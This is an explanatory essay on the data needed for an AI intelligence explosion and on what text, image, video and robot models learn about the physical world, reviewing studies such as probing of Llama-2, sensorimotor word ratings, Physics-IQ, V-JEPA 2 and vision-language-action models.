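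Davidson could answer again that data have been approaching the human ceiling without an obvious slowdown. In a footnote, Forethought also describes a version of the argument in which the effect reverses. If data get harder to improve as they approach the ceiling, the historical trend already includes this difficulty. Once past the ceiling, AI systems would no longer face a new obstacle each year, and progress would accelerate more than the trend suggests. Davidson leans against this version because copying what experts know seems quite different from creating data from scratch.

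His best answer is probably that the paradigm tax should shrink. With better learning methods, a model needs less material about each new invention, so this part of the handicap would have a negative k. Replying that better systems can also make data faster wouldn't be enough, because the growth of S already includes their extra work.

Nobody has measured k, and the ceiling and the tax could change it in opposite directions. I think Davidson shows that a one-time loss of human data would not by itself stop the acceleration, but not that the resources needed to replace those data will stay the same.

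Progress could still be fast without accelerating. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* credits the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt with the point that automating AI research would speed up progress even without an intelligence explosion. Davidson roughly estimates the speed-up when AI systems first match human researchers. If people and AI systems together supply ten times as much research labour as people alone, and labour accounts for about half of research progress, software would improve about three times as fast (√10).

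### A thousand people per job

The last phase needs data from the rest of the economy. Davidson suggests that for each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, which would capture about 300 years of experience. Skills specific to one person's role would take longer, because an AI system would have to shadow that person.

Three hundred years of recordings is plenty for a system that learns as efficiently as a person, but not for current models. Davidson estimates that today's language models are trained on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes. If a person needs three years to learn a job, the recordings contain only 100 times that much experience. The plan therefore depends on the explosion producing a far more efficient learner, whose methods also carry over from digital tasks to physical ones.

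Recording more people also doesn't cover a longer period. Filming a thousand farmers from March to June would provide 300 years of footage, but none of it would show the harvest. Brooks's complaint about touch applies to head cameras as well. These gaps wouldn't affect every job. Someone who processes insurance claims may do nearly everything on a screen and see most kinds of claim within four months.

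Davidson is more worried that firms will refuse to take part. A company's private data may be the source of its advantage over competitors, and an AI system that learned from those data could end up working for those competitors. He notes that AI companies now win business customers by promising "we will never train on your data".

Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way." One of his answers is that an AI company could pay a firm more for its data than the firm expected to earn from it, because the AI company could combine the data with cheap AI labour and sell the result across the economy. It could also pay the firm in AI company shares.

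Davidson's own example shows how the market might fail to get firms to sell their data. Bread Corp, Butter Corp and Cheese Corp each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the sandwich industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the firm that held out is now the scarce supplier and takes $4. The two that sold share the remaining $1, which is less than the $2 they made before, so no two firms want to sell without the third. If all three agree to sell for $3 each, any one of them would do better by backing out. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is, and some firms might also refuse because their managers want to keep running them.

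Davidson puts more weight on exclusive deals, in which the AI company trains a system on one firm's data and lets only that firm use it. The firm keeps its advantage, but the system learns more slowly because firms don't pool their data. For example, a firm with 20 people in a job would collect less than seven years of experience in four months, rather than 300. Such a deal could still fail if the firm doesn't trust the AI company or its workers resist being replaced. Davidson thinks privacy law is a weaker obstacle, since companies already share sensitive data with cloud providers, though he accepts it could cause real delays in heavily regulated industries.

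Davidson expects competition to overcome most of this resistance, because once one firm in an industry adopts AI, its rivals will find it hard to hold out. He guesses that in competitive industries AI systems will learn to do most of the work within a year of the explosion. Places with little competition, such as a tax office or the only hospital in a region, could refuse AI for much longer without losing customers.

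## What text-trained models know about the physical world

How much data AI systems would still need from farms and factories depends partly on how much they have already learned from text. Researchers find out what a model has learned by examining its internal states or by comparing its answers to questions with people's answers.

### A map inside a network

A probe is a simple formula that predicts a fact about the input from a network's internal state. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used probes to look for a map in Llama-2, a family of text-only models from Meta. They fed the models place names, such as "Lake of the Ozarks", and recorded the vector that each model computed at the last token of the name. In the smallest model, this vector has 4,096 numbers. They then looked for one set of weights that would turn all the vectors into coordinates:

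$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

Each row of A is the vector for one place, Y contains the true latitudes and longitudes, and W contains the weights. The first term adds up the squared errors. The second penalizes large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the examples, and λ controls the size of the penalty. Fitting the probe doesn't change the network. The researchers judge the probe by how well the same weights work for places they left out when fitting it.

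Gurnee and Tegmark tried this with places around the world, across the United States and within New York City. A more complicated probe did little better than a linear one, which is partly why they concluded that Llama-2 represents location in a form that a linear probe can read. They used the same method on dates, such as the years when songs, books and films came out. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) later tested the smallest Llama-2 model on 17,381 of the American places and 29,503 of the works. Its probe, which allows the internal map or timeline to be curved, also found structure for both space and time.

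Since these models had only read text, the map must have come from text. How detailed it is can be harder to tell. Researchers often score a probe by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that it accounts for. Suppose a model knew which state each town was in but nothing about where in the state it was. If longitudes have a standard deviation of 15 degrees across the country and 2.5 degrees within a typical state, a probe that put every town at the centre of its state would still score

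$$R^2 = 1 - \left(\frac{2.5}{15}\right)^2 \approx 0.97$$

Leaving a whole block of places, such as an entire state, out of the probe's training data makes the test harder, because the probe never learns where that block is. *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024) summarises Gurnee and Tegmark's result on this test as showing that the features are directional, meaning that moving in a certain direction through the vectors roughly corresponds to moving in a certain direction on the map. *More than Correlation* (2023) also found low errors on unseen places when probing a different language model, including with probes fitted using geographic distance.

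A successful probe shows that a network's internal state contains the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the output changes, as they did with the network trained on Othello moves. An unsuccessful probe doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the network may store it in a form that the probe can't read.

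Colour is a more demanding case because people perceive it. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev et al., 2021) tested whether text-trained models arrange colour words in the way people see the colours, so that "orange" is closer to "red" than to "blue". The models recovered some of this structure. Abdou and colleagues thought a perfect match unlikely, since the way people use colour words depends on much besides perception. For example, people write "red tape" and "red wine", but "red" doesn't mean a typical red in either phrase.

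These results are less surprising given how often people write that one city is west of another, or that a sunset was orange and red. People rarely describe how an apple shifts in the hand as the stem gives way, so a good map of Missouri is weak evidence that a model knows anything about that movement.

### Ratings of 4,442 words

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested models' knowledge of the senses and the body more directly. It compared models with people on 4,442 English words, using ratings from two earlier surveys with 829 and 3,500 participants. Some questions were about general qualities, such as how pleasant or easy to imagine something is. Others were about how much people experience it through each of six senses, including the sense of what is going on inside the body, or by moving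 each of five body parts. Most people would presumably rate "flower" high for smell and low for the torso.

The models got almost the same instructions as the people. At first the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers instead asked them what humans experience.

Agreement was highest for the general qualities, lower for the senses, and generally lowest for movement. The study's 2023 preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues), gives some of the correlations for OpenAI's models. A correlation of 1 means the model ranked the words in the same order as people, and 0 means the rankings were unrelated.

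| Question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| How pleasant is it? | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| How easy is it to imagine? | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How much do people experience it by seeing? | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How much do people experience it by moving their feet or legs? | 0.38 | 0.58 |

People also disagree with each other, so the researchers checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed among themselves. They tested four models, the other two being Google's PaLM and Gemini. They found no sign of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons for the general qualities, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. GPT-4 accounted for all six in the senses and movement, including one for touch.

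Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why movement was hardest. Text may not describe movement very often, or concepts of movement may depend more on having moved. More text about movement would help if the first reason is right, but it might not if the second is. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. In their commentary on the study, *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (2025), Ciaccio and Rinaldi raise the related question of how much sensory experience language already contains.

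A model can have the information it needs to rate words well and still rate them poorly. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and motor ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. Training raised the correlation between the model's ratings and people's, in how similar words are to each other across all the ratings, from 0.19 to 0.72. A version trained only on Dutch sensory ratings also improved on English words, and even on questions about movement.

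This extra training used only numbers that people had typed, with no cameras or touch sensors. The model almost certainly had most of the relevant knowledge already and needed to learn how to apply it to the task, because its ratings of 1,572 new words improved so much. But the improvement was narrow. When Wu and colleagues trained a version on similar material in question-and-answer form, it did no better than the original at rating words on 5 of the 11 senses and body parts. So the training may have taught the model more about how people use a rating scale than about the things the words describe.

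### What models leave out unless someone asks

Those models are fairly old or small. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each model listed four properties or situations it associated with each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: sensing and movement, emotions and internal states, social life, and word associations.

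They then measured whether models and people used each category for the same words. For example, people might mention feelings half the time for "grief" and almost never for "theory". A model that followed this pattern would correlate highly with people, even if it mentioned feelings less often overall.

The highest average correlation for any model was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. The models gave too many word associations and too few emotions. They were much more like each other than like people, and larger models did no better. In a second experiment with 236 abstract words, the best correlation was 0.33, compared with 0.91 between groups of people.

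This gap may be smaller than it appears. In the first experiment, people responded to German words and the models to English translations, although this doesn't explain the similar result in the second experiment. The human figure also compares groups of people with each other, while the researchers averaged ten runs of each model. One person who made the lists ten times might fall well short of 0.97 too. The words were all abstract, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about physical knowledge. The models mentioned sensing and movement about as often as people did, but for different words.

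The models did far better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them directly to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly each word relates to colour, touch or the person's own movement. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated 0.89 between groups of people, and larger models generally scored higher. The researchers also looked inside two smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, which were still weak at rating the senses. For most scales, they found an internal feature that correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8.

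Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that current models have much of this knowledge but, when generating text freely, don't use it as people do. *The Zero Body Problem* (2025) similarly found that models could represent sensory content but didn't use sensory language in creative writing the way human writers do. The tuning that makes models follow instructions may have discouraged it. A chatbot that describes an orchard without mentioning the smell may therefore still have been trained on plenty of data about smells.

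### What images add

Training on images might help fill any gaps that text leaves. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were not, so Xu and colleagues checked whether the newer models had improved most on the questions most related to vision. A question's relevance to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

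This is suggestive, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. GPT-3.5 also started out very low on the questions about seeing and imagining, so it had more room to improve. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini takes images, but before its extra training, its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, the lowest of all 11 senses and body parts. Training on images is apparently neither necessary nor sufficient for good ratings.

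A cleaner test is to take a text model, train it further on images, and compare the two versions. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models, including six such pairs. The researchers wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people could answer by imagining a scene, and compared four of the pairs on them in text form. One question is whether the elbows are higher or lower than the hips when someone stands with their hands behind their back, and another is which fruit has the roughest skin.

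The version with image training scored higher in all four of these pairs, but by only 2.3 percentage points on average. In the pair built on Qwen2-72B, for example, the model scored 62.3% without image training and 63.9% with it. The best model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, while a group of graduate students scored 86%.

Nearly all of the shortfall was on visual questions. The text-only model Qwen-Max had the highest score of any model on these, at 61%, compared with 85% for people. On questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92%, while Qwen-Max and people both scored 88%.

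The models did better on colour than on questions about turning, folding or cutting an imagined object. One question was which way the bottom half of a "3" opens after a horizontal cut. The correct answer is left, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered up, explaining that the piece looks like the bottom of a sideways heart. When Yang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on some of their questions, its overall score on the rest rose from 58% to 79%. On the three hardest kinds of spatial question, it still scored only 67%, compared with 91% for people.

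Captioned pictures may be a poor way to teach this, because a caption usually describes what is in a picture, not how it would look upside down. Yang and colleagues give roughly this explanation and recommend video, touch sensors and practice in simulated or real environments. But their results apply only to the image training those models had. All 30 models are also older than the strongest ones in *The Grounding Gap*, so 69% is not necessarily the limit for today's models.

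Another of their results is more favourable to training on images. They tested whether a model's vector for a sensory adjective was closer to a synonym than to an opposite. Text-trained models often fail at this because opposites appear in similar sentences. A towel can be "dry" or "wet", but hardly anyone calls it "waterless". CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, was right for 75% of the visual adjectives, the best score of any model. The text model BERT was right for 70%, and most of the other models trained on images did worse than BERT.

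### How a network links a word to what is in view

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, studied how a network learns to connect a word with a scene. They trained small networks from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes about what was happening. Each word had two unrelated codes, one for its use in notes and one for its use in speech, so the networks started with no link between "book" in the note "takes book from mother" and the spoken word "book".

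The researchers then compared how likely the network was to predict "book" after a note that mentioned a book and after one that mentioned something else, such as a toy:

$$G = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{matching scene})}{P(\text{word} \mid \text{different scene})}\right]$$

If the matching note raises the probability of "book" from 0.5% to 2%, G is ln 4, or about 1.4. The average G over 100 nouns rose steadily during training. At first, the biggest gains tended to be for words whose two codes appeared together most often. This relationship later weakened while the gains kept growing, so the network had probably learned more than which codes appear together.

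Wu and colleagues traced much of the effect to a few attention heads in the middle layers. Attention heads copy information from one position in the sequence to another, and these heads carried information from the note to the position where the network predicts the spoken word. Switching them off cut the average probability of the right word by more than half, from about 0.8% to 0.4%. Switching off the same number of other heads made almost no difference. Unlike a probe, this intervention shows that the network uses the link.

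The "scene" in this version of the experiment is just more text, so the researchers repeated the experiment with photographs, using an image encoder that had never trained on language. They again found heads that connected the part of the picture showing an object with the word for it, although the effect was a little weaker. An LSTM, an older kind of network that compresses everything it has read into a single running summary, hardly learned the link at all when they trained it on the transcripts.

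So a network can learn which word goes with which object by predicting the next word, without anyone labelling the pairs. Whether such a link counts as grounding in Harnad's sense is a separate dispute. The experiment shows that a network can learn to name an apple in a photograph, but it doesn't test whether the network has learned that the apple will roll.

### What blind people know about how things look

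People who have been blind from birth also learn about colour mostly from language. In a 2021 experiment described in Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, Marina Bedny, Judy Kim and their colleagues asked blind and sighted adults what colour various objects commonly are, and how likely two objects of the same kind are to share a colour.

Sighted people agreed with each other more about specific colours. On the other question, the two groups gave the same pattern of answers. Both thought that two bananas or two fire engines would probably be the same colour, while two pairs of trousers might not. They also gave similar reasons, for example that a banana's colour is part of its nature and that a fire engine has to be easy to see.

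Blind participants could reason well even when they had a fact wrong. Nearly all sighted participants said polar bears are white for camouflage in the snow, while some blind participants said they are black to absorb heat. Polar bears do have black skin under their fur, and Trott quotes the researchers as saying it probably evolved to absorb heat.

In a 2019 study by the same group, blind participants also had much more trouble than sighted ones sorting animals by colour, according to Yang and colleagues. Yet people born blind can learn a good deal about shape, texture and size from descriptions and inference. Trott reports that blind and sighted people often give indistinguishable answers about whether an animal is furry or scaly.

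Colour is a surprising weak point, because "polar bears are white" is easy to put into words. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by memorising sentences, they should do well on it. Kim, Bedny and their colleagues think that people instead fit what they hear into theories about why things are the way they are. Someone with such a theory can infer that two polar bears will be the same colour, but not that they will be white.

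The language models in Yang and colleagues' tests were instead worst at questions about what happens when something turns or folds. They were better at colour than at the other visual questions, perhaps because so much text mentions it. People born blind turn and fold things with their hands every day, so their abilities are poor evidence that a model could do without touch and movement as well as sight. Nobody appears to have given blind participants the same questions as the models, so the comparison is rough.

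## Whether video models learn physical laws

Video shows what happens next, which captioned photographs rarely do, so a model that learns to predict video might pick up physics that text leaves out. It is hard to tell whether a model has done this. If it correctly continues a video of an apple rolling off a table, it may have learned something about gravity, or it may be imitating the many falling objects it has seen.

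Predicting events well, knowing the correct physical laws and controlling events usefully are separate abilities, and a video model could have one without the others. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from records of earlier ones, without a theory of gravity or any way to control the moon. A goalkeeper can stop a shot without knowing the equation for its path.

### Two ways to predict a video

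Most video generators are diffusion models. During training, a separate network compresses each video into a smaller grid of numbers, and the training procedure adds random noise to the grid. The main network learns to predict that noise by minimising

$$L_{gen} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_\tau, \tau, c)\|^2$$

Here ε is the noise, x<sub>τ</sub> is the noisy video, τ is the amount of noise, and c is whatever guides the model, such as the opening frames and a text prompt. To make a new video, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. A decoder then turns the result into pixels.

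Joint-embedding prediction, the approach LeCun favours, doesn't draw the missing frames at all. In Meta's V-JEPA 2, an encoder E turns the visible part of a video, x, into vectors. A predictor P uses these to guess the vectors for the hidden part, y. In simplified notation, training minimises

$$L_{JEPA} = \|P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y)\|$$

Ē is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Without some safeguard, the encoder could give every video the same vector, and the predictions would then be perfect but carry no information about the video. Comparing the predictions with the slower copy's outputs helps prevent this.

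In a film of an apple falling from a tree on a windy day, a generator has to draw every leaf somewhere, though nobody could predict exactly where, and it loses only the fine detail that compression removes. A joint-embedding model can omit the leaves from its vectors and keep the apple, but it might also omit something that matters later, such as a crack in the branch. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) acknowledges that the system's abilities depend on what its vectors capture.

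### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested diffusion models in a simulated world with known physical laws. They trained the models from scratch on up to 3 million short videos of simple events, such as a ball moving at constant speed or two balls colliding. Each model received three frames and generated the rest. A program measured the balls' speeds in the generated frames and compared them with the speeds in the simulator.

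In videos of a ball moving at constant speed, one of the larger models had an average error of 0.012 when the ball's speed and size were within the training range. The simulator's own videos had an error of 0.010 when measured the same way, so the model was nearly perfect. Outside the training range, its error was 0.427. More videos and larger models didn't reliably reduce this error, even though the model only had to keep the ball moving at the same speed.

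The models seemed to copy the nearest training example instead of learning a general law. After training on fast balls, a model tended to speed up a slow one. If the training videos included balls moving in both directions, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction without any physical cause. Another model was trained only on red balls and blue squares. In all 1,400 tests, it turned blue balls into squares and red squares into balls, so it was relying on colour more than shape.

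This is strong evidence that these models had not learned the law of inertia. It is weaker evidence that the same failure would matter in a model trained on a large share of the world's video, because few everyday speeds would fall outside its training range. Kang and colleagues found that models performed well at speeds missing from the training data if the gap was narrow and the data included speeds on both sides.

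The models also learned to handle new combinations of familiar objects. In a second simulated world, each video contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and sticks. A model trained on six of the 70 possible combinations produced physically implausible videos in 67% of tests on new combinations. Training on 60 combinations cut this to 10%. The larger training set also contained ten times as many videos, so variety may not explain the whole improvement.

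How a model generates frames may also affect how well it generalizes. Kang and colleagues' models processed all the frames of a video together. *ViDecide* (2026) compared this design with one that generates frames in order, using puzzles such as Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes onto targets. The models trained on Sokoban puzzles with up to three boxes and were tested on puzzles with four or five. They were also tested on FlowFree puzzles with larger boards than any in training. Models that generated all the frames together solved almost none of the larger puzzles, while models that generated one frame at a time solved 32–51%, and 38–74% after further training.

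So a video model can sometimes apply a rule to larger puzzles than those it trained on. But each push in a five-box puzzle looks much like a push in a three-box puzzle, while a ball at a new speed moves a distance between frames that never appeared in the training data, so the puzzle result doesn't show that frame-by-frame models would pass Kang and colleagues' test.

### Good orbits, wrong forces

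Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton found the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that could predict orbits accurately would also learn Newton's law. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. The data were coordinates, not video, so the network received the positions directly. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

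The researchers then gave the network some extra training to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The two masses are m<sub>1</sub> and m<sub>2</sub>, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The network predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for the formula that best matched its predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m<sub>1</sub>)), and three of the five left out distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

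The comparison may be a little unfair, because the orbits may have contained very little information about the planets' masses. A heavy planet and a light one that start in the same place at the same speed follow almost the same path around a sun, even though the force on the heavy one is larger. But that wouldn't explain why most of the formulas left out distance, which can be calculated from the coordinates.

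In a related Othello experiment, Vafa and colleagues took a network that already predicted legal moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments in which changing a network's internal board changed its moves, because a network can track the board well enough to predict legal moves without having a complete board it can use for other tasks.

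Vafa and colleagues cite an earlier project in which a network recovered the law of gravity from orbital data, with Newton's laws of motion built into its design. The network in their own experiment made nearly perfect predictions without recovering the law.

### Comparing generated videos with real ones

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduces Physics-IQ, which tests video models on footage of 66 real experiments, each filmed twice from three angles. In one experiment, a line of dominoes falls towards a rubber duck, which should stop the chain. A model gets either the first three seconds of the video or a single frame, usually with a text description, and has to generate the next five seconds.

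The scoring program marks where things move in the real and generated videos. One measure divides the area where both show movement by the area where either does. If a real ball's path covers 100 grid squares, the generated path covers 120, and they share 80, the result is 80/140, or about 0.57. A second measure accounts for when things move, a third accounts for how much movement occurs in each place, and a fourth compares the pixels directly. Two real takes of an experiment never match perfectly, so a combined score of 100% means the generated video matches the real one as well as two real takes match each other.

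In early 2025, the best of eight models, VideoPoet, scored 29.5%. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0%, though its videos looked the most realistic. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was asked to pick the generated video from a pair, it identified Sora's only 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of Sora's low score came from cutting to other camera angles, which isn't a failure of physics. Other mistakes clearly were failures of physics. For a scene in which an experimenter lowered a burning match into a glass of water, Runway Gen 3 generated a candle and showed the match lighting it.

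Scores on the benchmark later rose. Ecosyste.ms' *Physics-IQ*, a copy of the benchmark's project page, lists the model Magi-1 at 56.0% in April 2025 when given a three-second clip. It scored 30.2% when given a single frame, perhaps because a photograph of a ball doesn't show how fast it is moving. SourcePulse's later summary, *physics-IQ-benchmark by google-deepmind*, gives a top score of 62.6%.

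Some of these scores reflected faults in the test. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, found problems with more than half of the 198 test videos. For 69 of them, the text description was unclear or wrong, and 59 contained movement that had nothing to do with the experiment. The researchers corrected these and scored each video separately:

$$s = \frac{1}{4}\left[\min\left(1, \frac{r_{MSE}}{v_{MSE}}\right) + \sum_{M} \min\left(1, \frac{v_M}{r_M}\right)\right]$$

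Here v is the generated video's result, r is the second real take's result, MSE is the pixel error, and M runs over the three measures of movement. In a retest of six models, 4 of the 15 pairs changed order, and the model previously ranked first fell to third.

*StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports that its own model, given a single frame, scored 45.5% on the corrected test, the highest of 17 models in a comparison based on the leaderboard of 16 September 2026. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reports 45.1% for a model given video. Both figures come from the models' developers, and both are less than half of what a second real take of the same scene would score.

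Even a model with perfect physics might not get the top score when videos are scored by squared error. Suppose a ball balanced on a ridge rolls 10 centimetres to the left or right with equal probability. A model that reproduces this exactly will choose the wrong side half the time and miss by 20 centimetres, so its average squared error is 200. A model that always leaves the ball on the ridge, which never happens in reality, misses by 10 centimetres every time and has a squared error of only 100. *What One Sample Cannot See* (2026) examines this reward for less varied videos as a possible reason why some models score higher with fewer denoising steps. It also points out that for 14 of the 66 experiments, the two takes from the centre camera are the same file, so the natural variation between them appears to be zero.

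### When the answer may come from the prompt

*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that a video model may make an apple fall either because it has learned how apples move or because the prompt told it to. Rädsch and colleagues therefore want a prompt to describe the experiment and what starts it, but not the outcome.

The wording of prompts can make a large difference to a video model's score. One model in *World Models Need a Physical Registry* scored 36.0% with its ordinary prompts and 43.6% with expanded ones. Its score for where things moved rose from 46.6 to 60.7, while its score for where and when they moved rose only from 31.0 to 33.6. The longer prompts may have removed ambiguity. The network was the same in both cases, so the gain can't have come from better physics in the network.

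This problem affects *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), a Google DeepMind study that tested the video generator Veo 3 on visual tasks it had no specific training for, such as solving a maze. The researchers gave Veo an instruction and had it produce an eight-second video of the solution. They argue that video models could become general-purpose systems for vision, as language models did for text. But Veo's software includes a language model that rewrites the instructions, and the researchers treat the two as a single system. They accept that the language model probably found the solution for some tasks, so success on those tasks isn't evidence that Veo learned anything from pixels.

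### Planning with V-JEPA 2

A model can be useful for control without generating realistic frames. V-JEPA 2, for example, first learned from more than a million hours of internet video. Its developers then trained a version that also takes the robot's movements as input, which makes it a world model in LeCun's sense. This second stage used only 62 hours of robot recordings, according to *V-JEPA 2*.

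The robot plans by comparing vectors:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and a picture of the goal into vectors.
2. The predictor works out which vectors would follow from many possible sequences of movements.
3. The planner picks the sequence that ends closest to the goal.
4. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

In symbols, the planner looks for the movements a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>T</sub> that give

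$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \|P(E(x_{now}), a_1, \dots, a_T) - E(x_{goal})\|$$

With this method, a robot arm could grasp and move objects in places that weren't in its training data. This supports LeCun's view that a system can learn most of what it needs by watching, then learn to act from a little robot data. But somebody gave the robot its subgoals. To put a cup on a shelf, for example, it might need one picture of the gripper around the cup and another of the cup above the shelf. The result is therefore better evidence that the method can usefully control short movements than that it can plan a whole job.

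Later researchers have used V-JEPA 2 to judge whether other models' videos are physically plausible. It predicts the vectors for part of a video and compares them with the actual ones, and a large difference suggests that something moved implausibly. *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) found that steering generators with this signal substantially improved their Physics-IQ scores without retraining them. It also found that V-JEPA 2 captures little about weight and friction, which are among the most important properties for a robot picking something up. This finding fits Brooks's complaint about what cameras leave out.

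A video can also be predictable without being physically correct. V-JEPA 2 can easily predict the next moment of a video in which nothing moves. *PhysForce* (2026), which uses this predictability as a training reward, had to filter out videos that were static, too busy or visually degraded. It also applied the reward only to the parts of the picture where something relevant was changing, so the background wouldn't dominate.

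### Worlds that respond to commands

Interactive world models generate video in response to a user's commands, like a video game without a game engine. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in 2025, creates a world from a text description and lets a user move around in it. MIRA, a 2026 model of the car-football game Rocket League, generates the views of four players at once. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports that MIRA runs at 20 frames a second on a single chip and stays coherent for an hour.

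At 20 frames per second, an hour is 72,000 frames for each player, and the model generates each frame partly from earlier ones, so small errors can build up. The usual training method makes this worse because the model sees only real past frames during training, but in use it has to continue from its own imperfect ones. When MIRA's developers tried that method, the generated game collapsed. They got stable results by adding noise to the past frames during training, which taught the model to cope with flaws. Using all four players' commands and views also helped, since a ball hidden from one player may be visible to another.

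*Esports World Model Dataset* (2026) reports that MIRA learned from 10,000 hours of matches between bots, each recorded from four views. DIAMOND, an earlier model of the shooting game CS:GO, used 95 hours of human play. Most of the physics MIRA learned comes from a program that people had already written. Predicting that program's behavior well for an hour is impressive, but it doesn't show that a model could learn the physics of an orchard, where no such program exists.

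In older systems, an agent practised in a small learned model of its environment and then acted in the environment itself. MIRA's developers hope that models like theirs will become accurate enough for this, but they leave real environments to future work. They also warn that MIRA reflects the bots' style of play. An agent practising inside it might try a shot that no bot attempted, and if MIRA behaves like Kang and colleagues' models, it would generate something close to a shot the bots had made. The agent could then learn a shot that scores in MIRA but misses in Rocket League.

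## How robots get data, and how their skill grows with it

A robot that practises inside a learned video model can pick up the model's mistakes, so developers still want recordings of real objects responding to real movements. These recordings are scarce. *EgoDex* (Hoque, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers who teach robots to use their hands have no equivalent of the internet text that language models learn from. People have to make the recordings on purpose, and each method misses some information.

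### Five sources of data

| Source | What it records | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control of a robot | Camera images, joint positions and the commands that moved the robot | What a person's hands would have felt |
| Hand-held gripper | The view from the gripper, its path and how far it opens | The arm's joints, and often the force of the grip |
| First-person human video | What the person saw and, with tracking, how their hands moved | Robot commands, force and weight |
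| Simulation | Everything the simulator calculates, including forces | Whatever the simulator gets wrong |
| The robot's own attempts | Images, commands and results, including failures | Anything the robot never tries |

Remote control gives the most directly usable data, because the recording contains the exact commands that the robot followed. But every hour of data takes an hour of both an operator's and a robot's time. With a hand-held gripper, a person does the task while holding a copy of the robot's gripper with a camera attached. This doesn't require a robot, so the person can record in any kitchen. But the robot's arm may not be able to copy some of the person's movements, such as reaching behind a tap.

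First-person video is cheaper still, since people can wear a camera while doing work they would do anyway, but ordinary video doesn't give finger positions. Hoque and colleagues at Apple used headsets that track every joint of each hand, and collected 829 hours of people doing 194 tabletop tasks, such as tying shoelaces. EgoVerse, a shared dataset described in *Zeva-Ego* (2026), has 1,362 hours from 2,087 people. Neither dataset records how hard people squeezed, which is the signal Brooks thinks robots most need. *Ego2Contact* (2026) proposes predicting touch from this kind of video, but that can't recover a force that left no visible trace.

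### From a picture and an instruction to a movement

A vision-language-action model usually starts out as a model that has already trained on text and images. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent example from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It works in four steps:

1. An image encoder turns pictures from up to four cameras, including frames from the last few seconds, into vectors.
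2. The main network, which began as Google's 4-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, processes these vectors together with the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints.
3. A smaller network called the action expert uses the result to produce 50 movement commands. Most of the company's robots take 50 commands a second, so this is one second of movement.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model then plans again from new pictures.

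Training adjusts the parameters θ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_t, \dots, a_{t+49} \mid o_t, c)\right]$$

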